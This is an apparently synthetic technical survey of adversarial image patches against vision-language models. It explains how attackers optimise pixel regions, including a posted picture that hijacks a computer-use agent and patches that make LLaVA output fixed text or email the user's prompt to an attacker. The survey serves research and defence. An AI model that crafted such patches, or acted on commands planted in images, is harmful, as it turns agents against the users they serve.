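# Adversarial sub-images: how patches inserted into a picture change the output of vision-language models

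## What an adversarial sub-image is

An adversarial sub-image, or patch, is a bounded region that an attacker designs and places inside a larger picture so that a vision-language model misreads or misreports the whole picture. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, or actions written as text. Some software agents use a VLM to operate a computer. The agent takes a screenshot, the VLM writes the next click or keystroke, and other software carries it out. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, studied what happens when the screenshot contains a picture posted by a stranger on a social network. The user has asked for something harmless, such as a summary of the latest posts. The picture looks ordinary to a person, but the attacker has adjusted its pixels, and the VLM writes the attacker's command instead of the next step in the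 user's task.

The attacker in this case can't change the user's request or the rest of the screen. The browser window, the other posts and the icons form the host image, which is the part of the picture the attacker doesn't control. Someone who hangs a poster in a street, or puts a sticker on an object in front of a robot's camera, has the same limits.

### From pixels to an answer

The common VLM design connects a vision encoder to a large language model through a small network. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a current open example.

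Before any of these parts runs, software usually resizes the picture, by rules that vary widely between models. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads every picture to a square and scales it to 336×336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The Qwen series started with a fixed input of 448×448 pixels and later switched to a variable resolution, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Under the limits in Anthropic's *Vision* guide, a 1920×1080 screenshot reaches Claude 4.7 and later models at full size, while earlier models receive it at 1456×819. OpenAI's default setting for GPT-6 Astra keeps all but very large pictures at their original size, while a lower setting reduces a 2048×2048 picture to 1600×1600. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which may erase an attacker's pattern if it was computed on the original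 pixels without allowing for the resizing.

The vision encoder then divides the picture into small squares and turns them into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. (Engineers call these squares patches as well, an unlucky clash with the attacker's patch.) In LLaVA-1.5 the grid is 24×24, which gives 576 squares of 14×14 pixels. The connecting network projects the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Some models also merge neighbours at this point: Qwen3-VL compresses each 2×2 block of vectors into one. What comes out are the visual tokens, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) accordingly describes LLaVA-1.5's encoder as a "visual tokenizer". The visual tokens join the tokens of the user's text in a single sequence, from which the language model produces its answer one token at a time. With r for the resizing, E for the encoder, P for the projection and q for the text prompt,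 the whole chain is

v = P(E(r(x))),  p(y | x, q) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | v, q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where v stands for the visual tokens and y for the answer. Qwen3-VL adds a complication: it also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so information from any one region enters at several depths.

Anthropic's models divide an image into squares of 28×28 pixels, each of which becomes one visual token, so a full-size 1920×1080 screenshot becomes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. A 280×280-pixel banner aligned with the grid accounts for 100 of them, just under 4 per cent. Those 100 tokens are in the same sequence as the rest, with no label to show that they came from a third party.

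### Where the pixels may change, and by how much

Two separate limits describe what an attacker can do to a picture: which pixels may change, and how far each may move. Most work on adversarial images has limited only the distance. In a full-image perturbation the attacker adds a pattern δ to the picture x,

x′ = x + δ, with every |δ| ≤ ε

and the small number ε caps the change to each colour value. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, for instance, allowed 16/255, so that a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 could move by at most 16 steps.

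A patch attack limits the place:

x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙T(p)

Here p is the patch, T is a random placement or distortion of it (a shift, a rotation, a change of size or brightness), and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch lands and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch completely replaces the host image inside the mask and leaves it unchanged outside. The formula contains no ε, so the patch may take any colours.

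Surveys of the field use much the same division. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates "global" from "patch" perturbation and expresses the patch case with a mask. Of the ten attacks on VLMs by visual perturbation in its list of representative work, eight are global. The other two plant a backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, typically through its training data, so that a trigger in the picture later activates the backdoor. This differs from designing a region that misleads a finished, untampered model.

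The global/patch division also runs two things together, because global attacks are usually faint and patches are usually conspicuous. All four combinations exist:

| Where pixels may change | Small change (at most ε per colour value) | Unlimited change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | A photograph with faint noise spread over all of it | A synthetic picture that no longer resembles a photograph |
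| Region only | A posted picture with faint noise, inside an otherwise untouched screenshot | A conspicuous sticker or square that covers part of the scene |

Liu and Lao's method belongs in both cells of the top row. It computes a free synthetic image, which they concede looks nothing like a real photo, and then converts its effect into faint noise for ordinary photographs. The picture posted in the opening case belongs in the faint, regional cell, whose formula is x′ = x + m⊙δ with |δ| ≤ ε. The attacker could have posted any picture, but people are unlikely to notice a small change, and it does not disturb the agent's screen parser, a program that marks the buttons, text and images in the screenshot before the VLM receives it.

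There is some dispute about whether patches or noise spread over the whole picture are easier to see. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a few altered squares disturb a picture less than noise over all of it, though they acknowledge that the squares stand out locally. Their squares are slightly unusual, however, because the procedure can pick them from anywhere in the picture. It starts with those to which the model's answer is most sensitive and adds more until the attack works or it reaches a preset maximum. Someone who controls only one posted image or one poster can change only that part of the picture.

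### How an attacker computes the pattern

Most of these patterns come from gradient-based optimisation. A neural network is a long calculation, so calculus can show how much a tiny increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the score of the answer the attacker wants. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The attacker changes each permitted pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Where a limit ε applies, the attacker moves any pixel that has exceeded it back to the limit after each step, which is called projected gradient descent. Training uses the same method to adjust the network's weights, which stay fixed during an attack.

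In a worked example from NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, an open VLM called PaliGemma 2 is given a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The attack tries to raise the model's raw score for "go" relative to its score for "stop". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but after twenty, "go" led by 13.7 to 5.6. When the attacker targeted "eject" instead, the model gave that answer, which the designer of a traffic system probably wouldn't have planned for.

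Those changes covered the full image. NVIDIA then restricted the optimisation to a white square in the picture, which represented a sticker. It called the resulting patches brittle because they have to be in exactly the right place, and shadows, lighting or camera noise can stop them from working.

The standard remedy for this weakness comes from work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called it expectation over transformation. The attacker stops optimising one fixed picture and optimises the average result over many altered versions of it:

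maximise over x′: E over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ]

where y* is the class the attacker wants and t is a transformation drawn at random, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a dose of camera noise. Each step draws fresh transformations and follows the slope of their average, so features that help from only one angle cancel out and features that help from most angles remain. A penalty in the full objective keeps the result close to the original in appearance.

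Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random transformations, and on average the classifier assigned the attacker's class 96.4 per cent of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised for the class "rifle". Out of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class and 2 as a turtle. A printed baseball was less effective, with 59 photographs classified as its target, "espresso". Making a change work under a wider range of transformations generally requires making it larger and more visible.

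### The 2017 patch and what came after

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined this averaging with the idea of replacing part of a picture outright. Researchers had already fooled face recognition with patterned glasses and sign recognition with stickers, but each of those objects suited one face or one sign. Brown and colleagues averaged over host images and positions as well as distortions:

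maximise over p: E over x, t, l of [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies the distortion t to the patch p and pastes the result into the host image x at location l, much as the mask formula does. Because x varies during the optimisation, the patch cannot depend on any particular background. This makes it a universal patch, one sub-image meant to work across many host images (or, with VLMs, many prompts).

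Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a table with a banana on it. The classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but when they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. As a control, they also pasted an ordinary photograph of a toaster into the test images. It fooled the classifiers far less often than the optimised pattern did, so the effect does not come merely from showing the classifier another object. They also disguised the patch by making it resemble a tie-dye pattern, and it kept much of its effect.

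"Adversarial Patch" attributes the toaster sticker's success to the way classifiers are trained. A classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. For systems that label each object separately, the paper expected a toaster patch to be labeled a toaster without affecting the rest of the scene. A VLM doesn't fit neatly into either category because its answer can mention every object in view, so the toaster result alone does not show whether a patch can override the rest of the picture for a VLM.

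Another paper from the same period, LaVAN, showed that a small block of visible noise could mislead a classifier without covering the main object, according to *InfraQR* (2026). Later work, summarised in *PatchCleanser* (2021), extended patches to object detection and the labelling of image regions, and found ways to make them without access to the model's internals. Patches against VLMs are more recent. Ai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet investigated them, but Aichberger and colleagues had studied them in posted pictures a year earlier. *InfraQR* places a patch at the edge of infrared images to attack models that write captions and answer questions.

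### What the attacker knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model's weights and gradients. The traffic-light example depends on that access. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the weights and must either query the target model or use another model in its place.

Ai and colleagues' method works by querying the model. It blanks out one square of the picture at a time and measures how much the meaning of the model's answer changes. It then fills the most sensitive square with noise, tries small random variations, and adjusts the noise in the direction of those that shift the answer as the attacker wants. It uses the model's replies in place of the gradient, which requires many queries.

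An attacker can compute a patch on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then try it on the real target. A patch transfers if it works on a model that was not used to make it. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by optimising a patch on four classifiers and evaluating it on a fifth. They also optimised a patch on all five and scored it on the same five, which does not test transfer. In the transfer test, a patch that worked at any position and produced a chosen class had to be much larger than the change needed to make a model misclassify a single picture in a white-box attack. The printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the view.

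Many attackers would have partial knowledge of the model, which Dai and colleagues call grey-box. They note that most attacks on large VLMs go through the encoder or the projection rather than the language model. Partial knowledge is a realistic assumption because some VLMs contain a vision encoder that anyone can download. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses a version of CLIP, a widely shared model that matches images with captions.

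Universality is easy to confuse with transfer. A universal patch works on host images or prompts that were not used to optimise it, while transfer means working on new models. The picture posted in the opening case was universal, since it worked on new screens and requests, but it did not transfer to a new VLM.

### Three outcomes that share one number

Suppose a VLM receives a street scene with a red light and a patch somewhere in the frame. If the patch causes disruption, the output becomes wrong in no particular direction, and the model might describe a fruit market or produce rambling text unrelated to the picture. If it causes a targeted change of content, the model reports in its own words a falsehood the attacker chose, such as that the light is green. If it gives exact-output control, the model writes one particular string, token for token.

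Exact-output control is by far the strictest demand, because the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 50-token string has a probability of 99 per cent, a model that samples at random will produce the complete string only about 60 per cent of the time. This strictness matters for agents that operate computers, because the software behind them acts only on instructions in a fixed format, and a nearly correct string may do nothing. The distinction between a false report and an exact string matters less for one-word answers, such as "Go" in the traffic-light example, which is both.

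Studies summarise this as an attack success rate, the share of trials that meet the study's own criterion. Liu and Lao measured how much the rate depends on that criterion. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers from four open VLMs, one to a clean photograph and one to the same photograph with faint noise across the full image. A string comparison, which also counts rewording as a difference, found a difference in 66.4 per cent of the pairs. A language model acting as judge rated the change as substantial or complete in 46.6 per cent. Some trace of the attacker's chosen content appeared in 50 pairs (0.756 per cent), and the chosen phrase appeared word for word in two.

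The 66.4 per cent is an average across models that behaved very differently. BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs, never changed its answer, while the others changed theirs at least 99 per cent of the time. The low figures for chosen content should not be applied to patches, because this attack converts its signal into faint noise through a second network that, according to Liu and Lao, loses part of the message. They also checked their judge only against another language model. But the results under the criteria differ about ninetyfold, far too much for these doubts to explain.

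A single paper can also use inconsistent criteria for success. Ai and colleagues define a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the preset text exactly, but their algorithm stops as soon as the output is similar enough in meaning. In the terms used above, the algorithm can stop after a targeted change of content, without achieving the exact-output control that the definition requires.

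### Optimised patterns and readable text

A sub-image can also mislead a VLM with readable text, such as a sign bearing a false statement or an instruction. Making one takes no gradients, and people can read it too. Dai and colleagues therefore list typography separately from visual perturbation, and note that attacks on models with a single kind of input have no equivalent. An optimised pattern exploits the particular weights on which the attacker computed it, while a readable sign needs only a model that can read. Developers work hard to give models this ability. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team gathered 30 million training samples for reading text in images.

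## How a small region can change the whole answer: theory and measurements inside the model

An adversarial patch covers only some of the visual tokens, so its influence has to spread to change what a VLM reports about the rest of the picture. For example, an encoder that divides a 224×224-pixel picture into squares of 14×14 pixels produces a 16×16 grid, or 256 tokens. A 60×60-pixel patch covers 7.2 per cent of the picture. Depending on its position, it spans five or six squares in each direction and so touches between 25 and 36 tokens. It fills only 9 to 16 of those squares completely, and the others still contain some of the host image.

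At least 220 of the 256 tokens therefore start without any information from the patch. The encoder can spread the patch's content to them, the language model can rely too heavily on the few tokens that contain it, or both may happen.

### The size of the change

Researchers often measure a change to a picture by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With values from 0 to 1 and three colour channels, the picture above has 150,528 of them. A full-image perturbation limited to 4/255 per value can be at most

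(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1

while the unrestricted patch can reach

√(3 × 3,600) ≈ 104

The patch reaches 104 only if every value inside it changes from one end of the scale to the other. On a mid-grey background, its maximum is 52. Still, to match 104, full-image noise would need a limit of about 68/255, which is plainly visible. A patch can therefore be a large change even though it covers a small area.

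The comparison doesn't show that the patch is 17 times as effective, because Euclidean length ignores how sensitive the model is to each pixel. By the same formula, an unrestricted patch of 4×4 pixels (6.9) also exceeds the full-image noise. For small changes, the attacker's gain is roughly the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. If the sensitivity were spread evenly over the picture, the patch could gain at most 0.072/0.0157, or about 4.6 times as much as the noise. This estimate becomes unreliable for changes as large as a patch's.

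Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, measured how much the arrangement of a change matters. They attacked several image classifiers, including DeiT-S, on 2,500 photographs. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, the type of network that many VLMs use as their encoder. It divides a picture into 196 squares, and the attacker could alter one or several of them. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5, DeiT-S classified 67.2 per cent of the photographs correctly if the whole change went into one square, but 53.5 per cent if the attacker divided the same amount among four.

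They also compared the transformer DeiT-S with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which combines each pixel first with its neighbours. The number of altered pixels was fixed at 0.5 per cent of the picture. When all the altered pixels lay in one square, DeiT-S was 7.9 per cent accurate and ResNet-50 24.0 per cent. When the attacker could scatter them anywhere, accuracy fell to 3.6 per cent for DeiT-S and 0.16 per cent for ResNet-50. Confining the attacker to one region thus protected ResNet-50 much more than DeiT-S. With a tenth as many altered pixels in one square, however, DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 (69.0 against 57.0 per cent).

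### How self-attention spreads the patch

Vision transformers exchange information between squares through self-attention. At each layer, the network computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows into the first:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d,  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),  oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

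Here d is the dimension of the vectors, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and oᵢ is the attention output for token i. A patch can affect either factor in the last sum, by changing its keys to attract more weight or by changing its values so that the same weight carries different content.

Because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, a patch needs only a modest lead to supply much of what every token receives. If all 256 keys match equally well, the 25 tokens of the example patch supply 9.8 per cent. If their scores are 2.2 higher than the rest, they supply half. A single token would need a lead of 5.5 to do the same. Every token now contains some information from the patch, and the next layer mixes the tokens again. Real encoders run many such calculations, called heads, in parallel at each layer and add the results to what each token already held, so the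 original content isn't lost at once.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) shows that one key can attract nearly all the queries only under certain conditions. If queries and keys form two separate clusters, moving a key towards the queries brings it closer to all of them at once, but if they are intermingled, moving it towards some queries takes it away from others. Long vectors make this easier, as do large weights in the matrices that produce queries and keys. Training creates such weights. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the combined matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of 61 after training, compared with 0.8 before.

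Ordinary gradient attacks tend to overlook this weakness. The function that turns scores into weights is nearly flat over much of its range, and the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards high raw scores for the patch's key, before the exponential:

maximise over p: classification loss + (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ*

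where j* is the patch's token and n the number of tokens. (The full version normalises the queries and keys and combines all heads and layers.) They put a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs, where it filled exactly one token and 0.5 per cent of the picture. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent to 13.5 with the ordinary loss and to 2.6 with a version of the new term aimed at the token that collects evidence for the class. A better optimiser alone brought it to 3.1, and the two together to 0.1.

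The extra term matters less than these figures suggest. It gave no consistent benefit when the patch had to produce one particular class. Fu and colleagues used a similar term, applied after the exponential, but most of the damage came from the ordinary loss. Their term lowered the accuracy of DeiT-B, a larger model, by only three points, from 22.1 to 19.0 per cent. Adding it to the ordinary loss without correcting for conflicts between the two gradients made the attack far weaker and left accuracy at 63.5 per cent.

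Lovisotto and colleagues also ran a causal test on DETR, an object detector that passes a picture through a convolutional network and then a transformer. A patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the picture reduced one version's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100, even though the scoring left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch. When the researchers replaced a single key, out of at least 625, with the key from the clean picture, the score rose to 48.9. For a patch made with the ordinary loss, the same replacement raised the score only from 31.8 to 33.4. So one token capturing attention can cause nearly all of the failure, but a patch can also do considerable harm in other ways.

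### Hiding a region from the encoder

The opposite manipulation has been tried on complete VLMs, as a privacy measure. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, tried to stop a VLM from seeing an object while leaving the rest of the picture readable. Their method adjusts the pixels to reduce both factors in the attention sum for the tokens R that cover the object:

minimise over δ: Σ over layers and heads, j in R: [ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ + λ‖vⱼ‖ ]

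The target is a region, but the change δ may fall anywhere in the picture, so this is a full-image perturbation rather than a patch. It was tested on 1,000 photographs in which the VLMs had correctly detected the object, by asking them whether the object was in the image. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each VLM still detected the object.

| Model | Lower attention only | Lower values only | Both |
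|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 1.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

The attention term was essential for LLaVA-1.5 but added almost nothing to the value term for InstructBLIP. With the value term alone, the method tended to blur the object in LLaVA-1.5's pictures, and the model named something related instead. The models may differ less than this suggests, because the method acted on only the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder but on 24 layers of the other models' encoders.

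VIP changes pixels, which affect everything downstream, so it doesn't isolate attention as replacing the keys in DETR did. The objects were also large, filling about 62 per cent of the picture on average, so the attack may have disrupted the VLM's processing of the whole scene, which could also make it answer "no". Captions before and after the attack had a similarity of 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.30 for the other two, where 1 means identical in meaning. An alternative attack that only distorted the region's features scored lower, at 0.38 for LLaVA-1.5, so VIP preserved more of the scene, but far from all of it.

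When the researchers extended the method from 24 to 32 layers, detection rose again, from 6.1 to 65.4 per cent for BLIP-2. They suggest that tokens in late layers no longer correspond to particular squares because attention has mixed the tokens together. Average attention maps fit this explanation, since tokens attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours up to about layer 24. But the 32-layer version also changed the pictures much less, so a failed optimisation could also explain the rise.

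### Damaged tokens after the encoder

The projection could filter out some of the damage before it reaches the language model. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Break the Visual Perception*, using full-image noise of at most 8/255 computed with the vision encoder alone. Their method, VT-Attack, jointly maximises each token's distance from its original value, its distance from the centre of its original cluster, and the mismatch between the encoder's summary of the picture and a correct caption. The cluster term is needed because tokens from the same object tend to group together and can move without leaving the group.

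Wang and colleagues scored how well each VLM's caption matched the original picture. The attack lowered LLaVA's score from 31.9 to 20.3, while random noise left it at 31.7 and an attack through the complete model lowered it only to 24.9. The damage appeared in eight VLMs with several kinds of connecting network, so none of those networks restored what the encoder had lost. The damage also carried over to new questions. On Otter, another open VLM, they judged 71.5 per cent of answers to general questions wrong, compared with 13.7 per cent for the attack through the complete model. That attack depended on the prompt used to compute it.

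Steering the tokens to a chosen meaning is much harder than disrupting them, as VT-Attack did. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, also attacked through the encoder alone, on four open VLMs. They pushed the encoder's output away from its original value to disrupt the description, and pulled it towards the output for another photograph, selected at random, to control the content. A small language model judged the resulting descriptions. Disruption succeeded in 93.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, but the description matched the chosen photograph in only 1.6 to 47.1 per cent, depending on the model and the noise limit. For Granite-Vision, the most vulnerable model, doubling the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 didn't help (47.1 and 45.9 per cent), so the noise limit was not what restricted the attack.

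In both studies, the noise altered every visual token from the start. They measure how a VLM behaves once its visual tokens are wrong, but do not show whether a patch that initially alters only 36 tokens can corrupt the rest.

### What the language model reads

A language model's own attention layers let each new word it writes draw on all the visual tokens, including those under the patch. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested how much answers depend on the visual tokens, using ordinary pictures rather than attacks. Its method, activation patching, is unrelated to adversarial patches. The experimenters run a model on two pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and copy internal values from one run into the other. Copying them only at the last token left 90 to 98 per cent of the answers unchanged. Copying them at every position had a much larger effect. Copying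 them at the visual tokens alone kept 97 to 101 per cent of that larger effect in the LLaVA family, but 70 per cent in Qwen2-VL, where some of the visual information had apparently moved to text-token positions.

Only a few attention heads may matter for a given question. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pictures with and without one object and measured which heads in the language model carried the difference to the answer. A handful accounted for nearly all of it, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. A patch that corrupts the input to these heads may therefore not need to disturb the rest of the language model, though this is an inference from results on pictures without adversarial patches.

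For actual patches, the evidence inside the language model is weaker. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) mapped attention in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. With an optimised patch in the top left corner, the text tokens in the first layer attended mostly to the patch and much less to the robot arm and the objects. The last layer showed a similar shift. These maps agree with the theory but don't establish that the shift caused the errors. A token with a high attention weight contributes little if its value vector is small, and the weight may rise only because the patch looks unusual. Conversely, Lovisotto and colleagues found patches that made a classifier fail while the attention map of its last layer hardly changed.

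*Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack that deliberately changes the model's attention. During ordinary optimisation, some heads in the language model's middle layers gradually came to attend more to image tokens than to text tokens. The method strengthens this shift, and according to the paper, this makes the attack work on questions not used in the optimisation. This is better evidence than an attention map, although the attacker still changes pixels and may alter more than attention. Ai and colleagues describe the placement of their squares as following the model's attention, but they test each square by measuring its effect on the answer directly, without an attention map.

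### Resizing, cropping and tiling

All of this assumes that the patch reaches the encoder as the attacker drew it. LLaVA-1.5 would pad a 1920×1080 screenshot to a square and shrink it to 336×336. A 60×60 patch would then measure 10.5×10.5 pixels, smaller than one of the encoder's squares, and touch between one and four of the 576 tokens. The patch would have to be more than 320 pixels wide in the screenshot to guarantee that it again touches at least 25 tokens.

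When Lovisotto and colleagues used an 8×8-pixel patch, a quarter of one square, instead of a 16×16 one, the accuracy of the classifier ViT-B rose from 0.1 to 50.1 per cent and that of DeiT-B from 13.1 to 65.3. They computed a new patch for each size, so a patch designed at one size and then shrunk would probably do worse. They also tested the 16×16 patch on versions of the models that take 384×384 pictures, where it covers 0.17 per cent of the picture instead of 0.5. ViT-B's accuracy was still only 1.9 per cent, but DeiT-B's was 40.6. The success rate of targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, dropped from 77.1 to 4.0 per cent on DeiT-B. The versions differ in training as well as resolution, but covering a smaller share of the picture seems to hurt targeted attacks most.

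Higher resolution can help an attacker who controls every pixel. LLaVA-1.5's input has 2.25 times as many pixels as that of the other two models, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that this is why VIP worked on it from the first layer alone, with changes that were less visible.

Cropping can remove a patch entirely. If software keeps only the central square of a 1920×1080 picture, it discards 420 pixels on each side, including any patch there. A patch in the middle remains, and its share of the picture nearly doubles. Cropping and padding also shift the patch relative to the encoder's grid, which divides its pattern differently among the tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues found the vision transformers about as vulnerable to a patch in the centre as to one in the corner, but they had again computed a new patch for the new position. They mention work by Gu, Tresp and Qin in which a patch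 did generalise to different positions. An attacker can prepare for such shifts by optimising the patch's average effect across them.

Some VLMs divide a large picture into tiles, encode each one separately and often add a reduced copy of the whole picture. Suppose a model cuts a 672×672 picture into four tiles of 336×336. A 60×60 patch inside one tile touches 25 to 36 of that tile's 576 tokens, but the encoder's self-attention can't spread its content to the other three tiles. The patch can affect the rest of the scene only through the reduced copy, where it is 30 pixels wide and touches 9 to 16 tokens, or later, in the language model. If the patch lies across a border between tiles, the encoder never processes it whole at full size. Tiling should therefore weaken patches that depend on spreading inside the encoder more than patches that work through the language model. This is a prediction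 from the architecture, and testing it would require trying the same patch on one model with tiling on and off.

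## White-box experiments on photographs and screenshots

White-box experiments show roughly the most that altering one region of a picture can achieve with present methods. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used full access to one model to compare patches with full-image perturbations on the same tasks. The model was a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, which joins a CLIP encoder to the language model LLaMA-2. It is now old, and the attacks' success rates against it are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison is still useful.

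### One patch for every request

Someone who posts a picture online doesn't know what a user will ask about it. Bailey and colleagues therefore optimised each picture for thousands of prompts at once:

minimise over x: Σ over c of L( M(x, c), B(c) )

Here c is a user's prompt, M(x, c) is the model's output for picture x and prompt c, and B(c) is the output the attacker wants. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives every token of B(c) a high probability.

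In the simplest task, B(c) was the same sentence for every prompt, an invitation to download a guide from the attacker's website. The researchers optimised the patch on 52,000 everyday instructions from a public dataset and tested it on 1,000 others. They counted an answer as a success only if it matched the sentence exactly, ignoring spaces at either end. This was therefore exact-output control, with a patch that was universal across prompts but not across host images, because the photograph around it stayed the same.

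In a second, harder task, the model had to write a command that would email the user's prompt to the attacker. The command had to be worded perfectly, and the message had to contain the full prompt, though it could have extra words around it.

The table gives the success rates in per cent. The model's input was 224×224 pixels, from which the shares in the second column follow.

| Restriction | Share of pixels that may change | Fixed sentence | Email with the user's prompt |
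|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, at most 32/255 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Full image, at most 16/255 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Full image, at most 8/255 | 100 | 99 | 73 |
| Full image, at most 4/255 | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| Full image, at most 2/255 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed patch, 100×100 | 19.9 | 100 | 92 |
| Fixed patch, 80×80 | 12.8 | 100 | 79 |
| Fixed patch, 60×60 | 7.2 | 95 | 4 |
| Fixed patch, 40×40 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
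| Patch at random positions, 200×200 | 79.7 | 99 | 36 |
| Patch at random positions, 160×160 | 51.0 | 98 | 0 |
| Patch at random positions, 120×120 | 28.7 | 0 | 0 |

For the fixed sentence, a 60×60 patch in a known place did about as well as a change of 4/255 to every pixel. The success rates of both attacks collapsed at the next smaller size. The exact-match criterion probably exaggerates the attacks' loss of influence, because when the probability of getting each token right falls from 99 to 90 per cent, the probability of getting a whole twelve-token sentence right falls from 89 to 28 per cent.

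The zeros also don't prove that no smaller patch would work. Each optimisation ran for at most 12 hours on one graphics processor, and the results suggest that this was sometimes too short. In the email task, the attack succeeded more often with a limit of 4/255 (80 per cent) than with 8/255 (73 per cent). The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so the optimiser must have missed pictures that would have worked at 8/255. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, unlike the jump from 0 to 94 or 95.

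### The price of an unknown position

Bailey and colleagues also tested patches at random positions, drawing a new position for each picture during both optimisation and testing, much as Brown and colleagues had done with classifiers. The smallest patch that succeeded was 160×160 pixels, about seven times the area of the 60×60 patch that was enough at a fixed position. Because they tested only a few sizes, the true ratio could be anywhere between 4 (just above 120×120 compared with 60×60) and 16 (160×160 compared with just above 40×40).

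Even the 160×160 patch can shift by only 64 pixels in each direction if it has to fit inside a 224×224 picture, so it always covers the central 96×96 pixels. That central region is more than twice the area of the 60×60 patch, although a different part of the pattern covers it each time. The 120×120 patch, which failed, always covers only the central 16×16 pixels. The experiment therefore does not show that a small patch can work wherever it is placed.

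Bailey and colleagues could also make out words from the target sentence in many of the moving patches, along with a downward arrow and something like the Windows logo. None of these appeared in the fixed patches. They suggest that a fixed patch can exploit quirks of the model at one location, while a moving patch has to use features that the model interprets the same way everywhere. If this is correct, optimised patterns are less distinct from readable text when the patch must work in different positions.

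### Copying a prompt and changing a fact

The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on the target output. At 60×60 pixels, success fell from 95 per cent for the fixed sentence to 4 per cent for the email, and with the 160×160 moving patch it fell from 98 per cent to 0. The model can repeat a fixed sentence while ignoring the user's prompt, but to send the email it has to copy the prompt into the right place, so the patch must redirect the model without destroying its ability to follow text. The attack also worked on other pictures. With a full-image limit of 32/255, the average success rate was 90 per cent across five other photographs and differently worded templates.

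For comparison, the researchers ran a text attack that used gradients to search for 32 tokens to append to the user's prompt. It produced the fixed sentence in 13.5 per cent of tests and never produced a valid email. In most of the failures on the fixed sentence, the model wrote the sentence and then added some wrong tokens, so a looser criterion would have given a much higher rate. The text attack also had to choose whole tokens, while an image attack can adjust each pixel's value in tiny steps.

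In a third experiment, Bailey and colleagues wanted the model to answer consistently as if it had been told that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome. They could not easily write an answer consistent with the claim for every possible question, so they used the model to generate the targets. They gave it the false claim in text, recorded its probabilities for each token, and optimised a picture to make the model reproduce those probabilities without the text. Matching only the written answers would have provided little information for optimising the picture, since the claim doesn't change the answer to most questions.

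They then asked 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands, and judged the replies by hand. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, 85 per cent of the replies fitted the false location, and some added to the original claim by naming the Tiber as the nearby river. The figure fell to 40 per cent with a limit of 32/255, 5 per cent (a single question) with 8/255, and zero with 4/255. They did not try this task with patches.

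At 4/255, the same model repeated a fixed sentence 94 per cent of the time but never answered as if a false claim were true. Across many questions, a targeted change of content can be harder to achieve than a fixed sentence, though it is usually the looser demand, because the attacker needs a different answer each time and the answers must agree with one another.

### Failure on a model left out

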